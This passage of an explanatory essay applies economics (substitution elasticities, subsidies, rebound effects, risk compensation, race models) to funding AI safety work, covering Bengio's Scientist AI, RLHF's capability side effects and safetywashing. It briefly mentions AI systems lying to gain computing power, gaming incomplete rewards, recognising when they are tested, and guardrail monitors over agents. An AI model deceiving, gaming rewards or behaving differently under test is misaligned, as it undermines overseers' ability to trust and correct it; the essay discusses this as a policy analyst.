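Here Q is the quantity bought, P is the price, and k reflects how much buyers like each good for reasons other than price. If the clean price halves and ε is 3, the ratio of clean to dirty purchases rises eightfold (2³ = 8). If ε is zero, the ratio doesn't move at all. This table shows what happens to a clean good with 10% of the market when its price halves:

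| Elasticity | Clean-to-dirty ratio multiplies by | New clean share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 8 | 47% |
| 5 | 32 | 78% |

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) uses this elasticity to work out when a government can stop subsidizing clean technology. In its model, when the two goods are substitutes, scientists prefer to improve whichever technology is already ahead, because it has the larger market. A subsidy moves them to clean technology, and once that is far enough ahead, they keep working on it because it is more profitable. If the goods are close substitutes, dirty production then stops growing and the subsidy can end. If they are weak substitutes, clean technology makes the economy richer and people spend some of the extra income on the dirty good, so the damage keeps growing unless the government intervenes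 permanently. The line between close and weak substitutes depends on the share of production costs that goes to machines instead of labour, and is at an elasticity of 1.5 if that share is a third.

Acemoglu and colleagues expect renewable energy to be a very close substitute for fossil fuels if people can store and transport it efficiently. Even then, the best policy in their model combines research subsidies with a carbon tax.

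A close substitute also leaves some of the dirty good in use. Suppose the clean good starts with 10% of the market, the elasticity of substitution is 3 and the clean price falls by 90%. The ratio of clean to dirty use rises a thousandfold, and the dirty good keeps about 0.9% of the market. Cutting coal to that share would be a great success, but 0.9% might be far too much for an AI system that could cause a catastrophe by itself.

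### Most safety work is a filter

Classifiers, alignment training, evaluations and interpretability all need a model to work on. A company that wants software written can't buy a classifier instead of Claude. If classifiers were free, companies would want as many frontier models as before, or slightly more, since a model and its classifiers would cost less together.

Filters can still be useful. Removing 99% of the soot from every coal plant cuts soot as much as closing 99% of the plants, and it may even be easier, since nobody has to give up their power plant. The model by Acemoglu and colleagues leaves out this possibility, because its damage is always proportional to the use of the dirty good.

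A solar panel produces something its owner can use or sell, while a chimney filter mostly benefits the plant's neighbours. The plant's owner will usually install one only if the law requires it or somebody else pays. Customers likewise have little reason to pay for protection against an AI disaster that would mostly hurt other people. That kind of protection may always need a subsidy, even if its price falls a lot.

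Safeguards added to an AI model also have to keep working as the model changes. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, compares companies' efforts to patch their models to a game of cat and mouse in which the mouse keeps growing. In an April 2026 interview with Bengio for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin suggested that most people entering technical safety work have nevertheless chosen to help with patching. He said they reason that if patching the worst problems cuts the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, it achieves four times as much as a perfect design that removes the last 10%. Bengio replied that people should try both, since developing an alternative would cost a fraction of what companies already spend.

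### Bengio's Scientist AI

The most prominent candidate for a real substitute is Scientist AI, which is meant to predict what is true without having goals. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is developing it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design and a mathematical argument for its safety.

Ordinary language models learn to imitate what people write, and then to give answers that people like. Scientist AI would learn from much the same text, but most of it would be labeled "somebody claimed this", while proofs, program outputs and direct measurements would be labeled as facts. If the text contains the claim that the Earth is flat, the system has to explain why somebody wrote that, which includes estimating the probability that the claim is true. A user can then ask about the world directly,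 instead of asking what a person would probably say about it.

The training also never rewards the system for the effects of its answers. A system rewarded for making accurate predictions in the future might lie now, for example to obtain more computing power or to make the world easier to predict. Scientist AI only has to explain a fixed set of past data. Its developers are not even allowed to choose between two versions by checking which one's answers turned out better after release.

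The safety argument ends in a short formula:

Probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

At each level of accuracy, some share of randomly initialized predictors would be dangerous, and R is the largest such share. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards those errors. The formula follows easily once C has a limit, so the disagreement is about whether R and C are as small as they think, and nobody has measured either for a large system.

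The paper also gives requirements for the labelling process but no finished method. Its argument doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor.

That last gap matters commercially because, as Bengio acknowledges, the market wants agents. A predictor could replace a frontier model for some research and forecasting, but it can't by itself book a flight or write and test a program. LawZero therefore plans to start with a guardrail, so the best-known proposal for a substitute will first reach the market as an addition to other companies' agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the risk is too high. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, the guardrail would monitor systems such as Claude and Gemini, and LawZero intends to demonstrate its first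 working products in 2027.

A Scientist AI that acts as an agent is supposed to come later. The predictor would estimate which action is most likely to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. To compete, it would need about as much computing power as the best existing models. By the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists, and Bengio thought a full-scale model would take billions. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the money will pay for a Berlin office and a Canadian computing partnership.

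That should be enough for small tests. One plan is to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which Bengio says won't be competitive, and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. Another is to retrain an existing large model, which is cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee. The effect of retraining is also hard to measure. LawZero found that most open-weight models' test scores drop after almost any retraining, probably because their developers had tuned them to the tests. A lower score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that honesty made the model less capable.

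LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety, and Bengio expects it to be more capable than ordinary models because it learns causes instead of imitating opinions. Wiblin was sceptical, since companies would presumably invest in a better method if they saw one. Bengio answered that the mathematics hadn't been published yet and that the companies are too busy competing to consider a different method. Both explanations are plausible, and only a large working model will settle the matter.

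According to Wiblin, critics think Scientist AI may not matter by the time it is ready, because frontier AI is advancing so fast and costs so much to match. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the system would have the same kind of alignment failures as agents.

Bengio has good reason to be optimistic about the technology, but he makes only the weak claim about funding. He thinks a successful substitute would make regulation much easier for governments without making limits unnecessary. Most companies would use a safe and competitive way to build AI if they had one, he expects, but some developers would still choose the dangerous way.

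### Narrow tools and provably safe designs

A narrow AI tool can replace a general-purpose agent for the one job it does, and may be a better product. For example, a biologist who needs a protein's shape has no reason to use a general-purpose agent instead of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

But each narrow tool replaces a frontier model only for its own job. A company that wants one system to answer emails, analyse sales and fix software would need several tools and somebody to connect them. Frontier models sell largely because one model can do all these jobs, as well as others that nobody planned for. Narrow biology tools could still reduce the number of laboratories that need a frontier model, which would help if the tools were safer to distribute widely than a general model with the same knowledge. But narrow tools give a frontier developer little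 reason to stop training the next model.

A more ambitious approach is to build AI that can be proved safe. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an international laboratory that would first try to match existing models with a design that researchers could prove safe, and only then make it more capable. Their ideas included imitating human reasoning in steps that people can follow and separating the part of a system that models the world from the parts that plan and act.

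They admitted that none of these designs could compete with ordinary models given more computing power. Their laboratory would therefore be the only place allowed to train advanced AI, under a global moratorium for everyone else. If solar panels could sell only after a worldwide ban on coal, they would be a poor argument for subsidizing clean energy instead of limiting coal. Still, the claim that safer designs could not compete was a prediction, and they conceded that there was little evidence about such designs.

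The obstacles remained in 2026. Bengio said in the April interview that a design with a 100% guarantee of safety would require rebuilding AI from the ground up, and that many basic questions were still open. It would also need a mathematical definition of harm, which Bengio considers essentially impossible for anything involving people and society. Proofs are more realistic where engineers can state exactly what must not happen, and the UK's Safeguarded AI programme has funded work on such guarantees. No provably safe system yet offers the range of abilities that attracts buyers to frontier models.

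### Helping a safer developer win

If no safer product can replace frontier models yet, a government could try to replace reckless developers with careful ones. Computing power is an obvious thing to subsidize, because every developer needs it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models the effects of such a subsidy, with somewhat discouraging results.

In the model, developers compete to build a powerful AI system. Each buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

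performance = B · (computing for performance)^β

safety = A · (computing for safety)^α / performance^θ

A and B describe how productive a developer is at each task. The exponents α and β describe how fast safety and performance grow with computing, and θ describes how much harder safety gets as performance rises. Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of avoiding one.

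In the model, a developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance. With two developers at performance levels 3 and 1, the stronger one wins 75% of the time. The winner gets a prize if there is no disaster, while a disaster hurts everyone. Each developer therefore wants some safety, but computing spent on safety doesn't improve its chance of winning. In one version, every developer can cause a disaster, and in the other, only the winner can.

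Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles both kinds of computing. This multiplies safety, measured as the odds of avoiding a disaster, by 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). Starting from 90%, the chance of avoiding a disaster rises to about 91.5% if θ is 0.5, but falls to about 86% if θ is 2. Real developers would also change how they divide their computing, but the threshold is still α/β when Jensen and colleagues solve the model for identical developers. Cheaper computing makes the outcome safer if θ is below that threshold and more dangerous if θ is above it.

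So a government that made computing cheaper for everyone would reduce safety whenever performance outran safety. In that case, the model implies that computing should be made more expensive. Nobody knows the real value of θ, and it may change over time. If Cotton-Barratt is right that the required safety tax rises to a peak before it falls, cheap computing could be harmless for years and then become dangerous.

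Subsidizing a single developer can work, but the subsidy has to be enormous. With enough cheap computing, one developer gets so far ahead that its rivals can hardly compete, and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. In the model, this makes a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. A smaller subsidy may make a disaster more likely by intensifying the race. The good result also assumes that the developer cares only about winning. If it values a more powerful system for its own sake, it may use the extra computing to improve performance. Wiblin put the companies' combined spending at hundreds of billions of dollars, so LawZero's new funding is roughly a thousandth of that.

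Which developer receives the subsidy also matters, and common sense is a poor guide to choosing one. Jensen and colleagues call a developer safety-conscious if it believes safety is hard to achieve. When only the winning developer can cause a disaster, subsidizing a much more safety-conscious developer is better than subsidizing its rival. But subsidizing one that is only slightly more safety-conscious often reduces safety.

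They explain a similar result for developers that differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. If the careful developer gets the subsidy, the careless one cuts back on safety to keep up, and the careful one may be unable to offset the added risk. If the careless developer gets it, that developer feels less pressure to race, and the careful one gives up less safety to catch up. Subsidizing the careless developer can therefore be the better choice, though few governments would want to defend it in public.

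These results come from solving the model on a computer for many combinations of input values, so they aren't proofs. The model also assumes that no developer cares about safety for its own sake, and that none can enter or leave the race. There was little evidence in 2023 for its assumption that safety grows smoothly with computing. The model is more useful for showing that a sensible-looking subsidy could backfire than for predicting whether a particular one will.

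Developers can always move computing from safety to performance, so a government could avoid part of the problem by paying for something less flexible. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that offer cheaper computing only to developers who commit to a certain level of safety. Someone would have to check that the developers kept that commitment, and the subsidy would then come with a limit.

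## How safety research can make AI more capable

A better way to control an AI model often improves the model too, whereas a better solar cell does nothing to improve coal plants. Safety researchers use the term "capability externality" for a gain in general AI capability that safety work produces as a side effect. A government that pays for safety research may therefore speed up the technology it is worried about. Carbon capture is a closer comparison than solar power, because oil companies pump captured carbon dioxide into old fields to get more oil out.

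Safety work can add to capability in different ways. A safety method may make models more useful to customers. Studying how models fail may teach developers to train better ones. And people who care about safety may start or join a frontier developer, which then gains talent and money and puts pressure on its competitors. (Defensive tools can also help attackers, but that doesn't require the AI models themselves to improve.)

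### Feedback training, from backflips to chatbots

The most disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results, but nobody can write an exact reward for a task like cleaning a table. A system trained on a rough reward may score well by doing something nobody wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) aimed to reduce this mismatch between people's values and the goals of AI systems.

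They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which was better. A separate network, the reward predictor, learned to explain the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

Here R_A and R_B are the total rewards the predictor assigns to the two clips. If they are 2 and 1, it gives about a 73% chance that people will choose clip A. Training adjusts the predictor until its probabilities fit people's actual choices, while the robot practises getting as much predicted reward as it can. People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which people made in less than an hour.

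The method already improved performance in some of these experiments. In a driving game, an AI trained on feedback from people played better than one trained on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars.

Five years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned to predict internet text, which is a different skill from doing what a user asks. Contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's own answers, and OpenAI trained the model on both.

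People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Feedback training of the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that feedback training improved helpfulness more than making a model 100 times larger. For a company that sells access to language models, it is therefore a much cheaper way to improve the product than building a larger model.

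The safety gains were more mixed. When the model was supposed to rely only on text the user supplied, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when users asked it to be respectful, but it was no less biased. When users told it to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than GPT-3, presumably because it was better at following instructions.

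Feedback training also lowered the model's scores on several standard tests, though OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original training. A safety method can therefore lower a model's test scores and still make the product much more attractive.

Later safety methods built on this work. Anthropic says in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that its work on Constitutional AI would have been impossible without feedback training. Constitutional AI replaces many of the human judgements with those of an AI system that follows written principles. This helps with safety, but it also removes a bottleneck, since AI judgements cost less than contractors' judgements. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to teach models mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. This training doesn't need human preferences, but the feedback projects built some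 of the early software for training language models with reinforcement learning.

### Did it speed up AI by days or by months?

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Paul Christiano defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers need to try simple solutions before they can make progress on harder problems. Many of the more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need a way to learn from expensive human judgements.

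As for the harm, Christiano thought feedback training wasn't yet very important commercially. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted feedback training anyway once it became profitable. He thought avoiding it might have backfired, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then scaled it up more abruptly. He later said he would "wildly guess" that his work on feedback training and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

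Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was baffled by this so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought feedback training was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano gave more credit to the free, convenient chat interface and to improvements in the underlying model.

They then estimated how much sooner the money might bring powerful AI. If total AI investment was $200 to $500 billion, an extra $10 billion was 2 to 5% of it, which Christiano thought might bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks. He estimated that the ChatGPT release as a whole brought it forward by one to four weeks. Habryka expected more of the new money to go directly into general AI, and guessed 8 to 16 weeks.

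The estimate of a few days is for Christiano's own work, while the estimate of weeks is for ChatGPT, which had many other causes. Habryka gave feedback training at least half of the credit for ChatGPT's impact, so the training's share would be at least four to eight weeks by Habryka's numbers. All of these figures are guesses, because nobody can observe what would have happened without ChatGPT.

Some evidence came soon afterwards, when Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that behaved much worse than ChatGPT. Some people guessed that Microsoft had trained it by imitation instead of feedback, and Habryka concluded that imitation wasn't good enough for a commercial product. Others thought the problem was poor data.

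Another commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that if companies would have developed feedback training anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing, and if not, they did harm. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits. This is right, but timing matters for the harms as well as the benefits. If the method would have arrived a year later without safety researchers, they deserve credit for one year of its safety benefits and blame for one year of its commercial effects.

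Christiano also conceded that most of the follow-up methods didn't work well on models as small as GPT-3. Researchers could have worked on something else while companies developed feedback training. So the case for its safety value depends heavily on what the early start made possible, while its commercial value was obvious within months.

### When studying failures improves training

Safety research can also help developers without giving them a new method. In the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the human judgements at the start of training. The system sometimes learned to play Pong without losing points but also without scoring any, which led to extremely long rallies. This is a small example of a safety problem in which a system pursues an incomplete version of what people want. The result also gives developers a practical reason to keep collecting feedback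 during training, even if they have no interest in safety.

Research on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, known as "scalable oversight", has had a similar effect. One approach is to check each step of a model's reasoning instead of only its final answer. Ren, Basart and colleagues observe in *Safetywashing* (2024) that people increasingly used the term "scalable oversight" for this kind of feedback and for making models better at mathematics.

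Interpretability research could also make models more capable. Anthropic's nearly free check for misuse made a safeguard cheaper without making the model smarter. But if researchers could see why a model loses track of a long task, its developer would surely use that finding to fix it. The public might never hear about it, because Anthropic generally doesn't publish its capabilities research. The effect of safety findings on training is therefore harder to measure than the effect of a published method.

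Safety findings can also change how a model is trained without adding obvious capability. For example, Anthropic removed the data that had made a model good at recognizing when it was being tested.

### Safety-minded people at the frontier

In the exchange with Habryka, Christiano thought the bigger argument for harm was that people motivated by safety had helped to train language models at all. Anthropic's history supports this. At OpenAI, several of its founders had worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more computing power and data. *Core views on AI safety* says these results partly justified training GPT-3, and that the same team led the training. Scaling laws help safety researchers anticipate future models, but they also give companies a reason to buy more computing power.

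The AI safety community helped create one of the largest frontier developers. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they felt that OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community. The company now has more than 5,000 employees. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that its share sale in November 2026 raised more than $81 billion.

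Anthropic's first reason for being at the frontier is research. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow. Anthropic admitted in 2023 that this creates a difficult trade-off, because safety research might speed up the release of dangerous technology. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it right away. Because ChatGPT had not yet been released, the delay probably lost Anthropic a commercial advantage.

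Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of the 2017 feedback paper, also argues for a "race to the top", in which a responsible company raises standards for the whole industry. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, in which Amodei says this works far better from the frontier. He lists costly decisions that Anthropic made for safety, including supporting California's SB 53 and using strict filters against biological misuse.

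Calvin's criticisms included $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei regards the deals and the spending as ordinary business and defends dropping the promise as necessary flexibility.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signers call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They also object that Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the center's more specific charges include that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Amodei, however, says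 that Anthropic wanted a stronger SB 53 than California passed.

More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's first large project on feedback training for language models. But some signers want AI built as fast as possible, so not everyone can have signed to oppose speeding it up.

Neither side has measured how much Anthropic changed the pace of AI. Without it, its founders might have done similar work at OpenAI, and its investors might have funded another developer. Amodei's list is decent evidence that the company has given up money for safety, but it doesn't show that this made competitors safer, or that any such gain outweighs the added competition. A government that trains safety researchers should expect some of them to take jobs at frontier developers, where they may work on safety, capability or both.

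### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

A funder has to tell safety gains from capability gains before it can weigh them against each other. Ren and colleagues examined whether common safety tests distinguish the two. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that combined its results on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, weighting the tests to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. They then checked how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety test.

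In this table, a higher safety score always means a safer model. A correlation of 100% means that the models rank in the same order on capability and safety, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to score lower on safety.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes what is morally acceptable | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
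| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people like | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers hard science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. About half of the safety tests mostly tracked capability. A company could train a larger model, report better scores on those tests and advertise them as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They warn that researchers applying for grants have a similar incentive to present capability gains as safety progress.

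Whether a safety measure also rewards capability can depend on the formula alone. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Suppose one model gives every answer with 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another does the same at 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common measure for which lower is better, is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, because it also rewards accuracy. The Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration alone.

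The study is more informative about tests than about research. A high correlation may just mean that larger models will solve much of the problem without a subsidy. It doesn't show that work on truthfulness makes models more capable, or that the work is useless. A low correlation doesn't make a test good, since random scores would produce one too. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are now mostly of historical interest.

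Such correlations are hard to interpret. During 2025, leading models became more capable and did better in the automated audits that Jan Leike described. A ranking of those models might show a high correlation between capability and audit results because their developers had been working on both at once. The 2026 experiments by Sun's and Tice's groups avoid this problem by comparing similar models with and without safety training. General ability mostly fell with the training, so on those tests it had a safety tax and no visible capability externality.

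### What a funder could check

A funder could ask everyone it funds for the same kind of comparison, measuring safety and general ability before and after while keeping the model constant. That would catch a project that only made the model bigger. However, feedback training would have passed easily in 2022 because it lowered some standard test scores, and its commercial gain showed up only when people compared the answers. The funder would therefore also need to measure how much more useful the method makes the model to customers.

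If a method changes both safety and capability, a funder can compare the change in safety with the change expected from capability alone. Suppose models with a capability score of 60 typically score 70 on a safety test, and those with a capability score of 70 typically score 80. A new method raises a model's capability score from 60 to 70 and its safety score from 70 to 83. Ten of the 13 points gained in safety would be expected from the increase in capability, so only three are an additional safety benefit.

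This calculation needs many comparable models, and it can understate the value of a successful method. If every developer adopts a method that works better on larger models, safety will start to rise with capability, and the method will no longer seem to add anything. Ren and colleagues consider that a good outcome, because researchers can then move on to other problems. They also doubt that rules about how to use a test will last, because once a safety score becomes popular, developers will want to raise it by any means, including by making the model more capable. They prefer tests that exclude capability by design, as the better measure of calibration does.

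Finally, a funder could refuse to pay for anything that developers would fund themselves. This would save money and screen out many of the projects that would add the most to AI capabilities. But it would also exclude many of the safety methods that make AI products better, which are the ones most likely to spread without a legal requirement.

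## How safety gains can lead to riskier use

Safety research can increase danger, even without making any model more capable, if people respond to safer AI by using it more or taking bigger risks with it. Economists have studied both responses in older technologies. Extra use causes rebound effects, which the IPCC also warns about in clean energy. Behaving less carefully because one feels better protected is called risk compensation.

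### How much of an energy saving disappears

Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, give the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model should use 90, but its owner runs it a bit more and it uses 91. The rebound effect is the lost share of the expected saving:

Rebound = 1 − (actual saving / expected saving) = 1 − 9/10 = 10%

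A rebound above 100% means the more efficient machine increased total energy use, an outcome economists call backfire. William Stanley Jevons suggested in 1865 that this could happen in industry.

Direct rebound is the extra use of the improved product itself. For driving and household electricity in rich countries, Gillingham and colleagues put it at 5 to 40% of the expected energy savings, with most of the studies they trust between 5 and 25%. These studies mostly measure how people respond to fuel prices. If people drive 0.2% more when driving gets 1% cheaper, the extra driving cancels about 20% of the fuel savings expected from a more efficient car.

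Real programmes can do worse, because the new product often differs in other ways too. When Mexico subsidized new appliances, households with a new refrigerator cut their electricity use by only 7%, and households with a new air conditioner used more electricity. The new refrigerators may have been larger and the air conditioners quieter. A safer AI model is usually newer and better too, so it will be just as hard to tell why people use it more.

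Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021), in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, reviewed 33 studies of whole economies. Most estimated a rebound of 50% or more. These figures are higher partly because they include indirect effects. For example, drivers who save on petrol may spend the money on a flight, and lower demand for oil makes it cheaper for everyone else.

The economy-wide estimates are also much less certain. Most come from computer models, and the results depend heavily on how easily companies in the model can replace labour or machines with energy. One model of Spain gave a rebound of 87%, but its results ranged from 15% to 230% under other assumptions. Nearly all the models also assume the efficiency gain costs nothing, which leaves people with more money to spend on energy.

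Gillingham and colleagues don't think such models can establish the size of the effect. They roughly guess that the total rarely exceeds 60%, so the two groups disagree less than they first appear to. Both groups think efficiency usually saves energy, though perhaps less than half as much as an engineer would predict.

The result also depends on what one measures. In one study that Brockway and colleagues reviewed, more efficient homes reduced energy use but increased carbon emissions, because the homes had been using fairly clean electricity and the activity that replaced that use was dirtier. Similarly, a cheaper safeguard could reduce the harm from chatbots while moving people's money and attention to more dangerous agents.

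### Seat belts, airbags and racing drivers

Peltzman (1975) argued in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* that American drivers had responded to safety rules by taking more risks. According to Robertson's (1977) *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Peltzman concluded that extra deaths among pedestrians and others outside cars offset the lives saved inside them.

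Drivers want to be safe, but they also want to arrive soon. A seat belt makes speeding less dangerous for the driver, who may give up some of the added protection by driving faster. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, point out that this theory can't predict whether the driver ends up safer, because that depends on how much each driver values speed.

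Most later evidence suggests that riskier driving does not fully offset the gains from safety devices. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving but a much larger effect from the devices themselves. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset.

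Seat-belt laws provide a better test, because American states adopted them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belts saved lives, though fewer than the government's road safety agency had estimated, with no significant sign of riskier driving. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the data to 2019 and found that laws letting police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt cut deaths inside cars by 5 to 9%. Most of its estimates showed no increase in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but a few did, mainly those that gave populous states more weight.

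Winston and colleagues followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State, some of whom switched to cars with airbags or antilock brakes, and found that the devices had no significant effect on accidents or injuries. They suspect that drivers responded to the added safety by driving faster. But only 32 of the 646 accidents in their sample involved even a possible injury, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

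The clearest case of compensation comes from racing drivers. Essential Scholars' *Essential UCLA School of Economics* (2023) describes a study of NASCAR, the American stock car series, after it made head-and-neck restraints mandatory. Serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, but accidents per race increased. The restraints still made drivers safer, though the extra accidents may have been worse for spectators and mechanics.

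Frontier developers are more like racing drivers than commuters because they compete with each other and can use a safety margin to get ahead. Much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on outsiders, who resemble the pedestrians in Peltzman's study.

### When cheaper safety increases total risk

Suppose an AI service costs $100 plus $20 for safety checks, and better technology cuts the cost of the checks to $2. The customer's price falls from $120 to $102. Suppose also that demand has a price elasticity of −1.5, meaning that a 1% lower price leads to about 1.5% more use. (This is a different measure from the elasticity of substitution, which compares two goods.) Use then changes by a factor of:

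(102/120)^(−1.5) ≈ 1.28

People use the service 28% more. If every use is equally risky, total risk falls only if the risk per use falls by more than about 22%, because 1/1.28 is about 0.78.

| Fall in risk per use | Change in total risk | Rebound |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +28% | No saving expected |
| 10% | +15% | 248% |
| 22% | About 0% | About 100% |
| 50% | −36% | 28% |
| 90% | −87% | 3% |

When a safeguard makes AI much safer, the extra use it encourages offsets little of the gain. The danger arises when a safeguard gets much cheaper without getting much better. Anthropic's redesigned classifiers improved on both counts, at least in the company's own tests.

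The elasticity is invented, and a real company might keep the saving as profit instead of lowering its price. Cheaper safety is also a small part of why people use more AI. Roodman and Bye estimated a 13-fold yearly fall in AI costs, which at the same elasticity would increase use 47-fold, far more than the 28% from cheaper safety. Safety gains are more likely to increase risk by changing decisions about whether to use a dangerous system at all.

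### Rivals who switch to the more dangerous version

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models such a decision. In the model, two states race to use a powerful technology, such as a military application of AI, before they fully understand it.

Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, and after every round it has some chance of moving up a level. At level 3 the technology is safe and certain to work. At level 2 a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. At level 1 it can only wait or use a weak version that it barely understands. A state that wins the race gets a payoff of 0, and a state that loses gets −e, where e is between 0 and 1. If there is a disaster, both states get −1. Stafford and colleagues call e "enmity" because it measures how bad it is for a state if the other side wins.

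Take two rivals who are both at level 2, with e at 0.3 and a 5% risk of disaster each time one of them uses the weaker version. With the paper's other settings for this case, its equations give these results:

| Risk of disaster per use of the powerful version | Version both rivals use | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Weaker | 9% |
| 19% | Powerful | 20% |
| 12% | Powerful | 13% |
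| 8% | Powerful | 8% |

When the powerful version carries a 22% risk of disaster per use, it is too dangerous to be worth the better chance of winning. Researchers then make it slightly safer, both rivals switch to it, and the overall chance of disaster more than doubles. The research makes disaster less likely than it was at the start only when it has cut the risk per use to about 8%. A funder who stopped supporting the research at 12% would have made the world more dangerous than before.

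This result holds only if the weaker version is fairly safe and works moderately well, since otherwise the rivals wouldn't have been content with it. They must also not be using the powerful version already, because then making it safer simply helps. Bitter rivals are more likely to be using it already, so safety research backfires most easily between rivals who would otherwise have been careful. Stafford and colleagues prove the result for rivals at the same level, and their calculations suggest that it usually holds when one is ahead. It also holds with more than two rivals, or if a disaster hurts only the state that causes it.

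The model assumes that rivals settle on the least dangerous pattern of behaviour open to them, so real rivals could behave more dangerously. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) uses a related model and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

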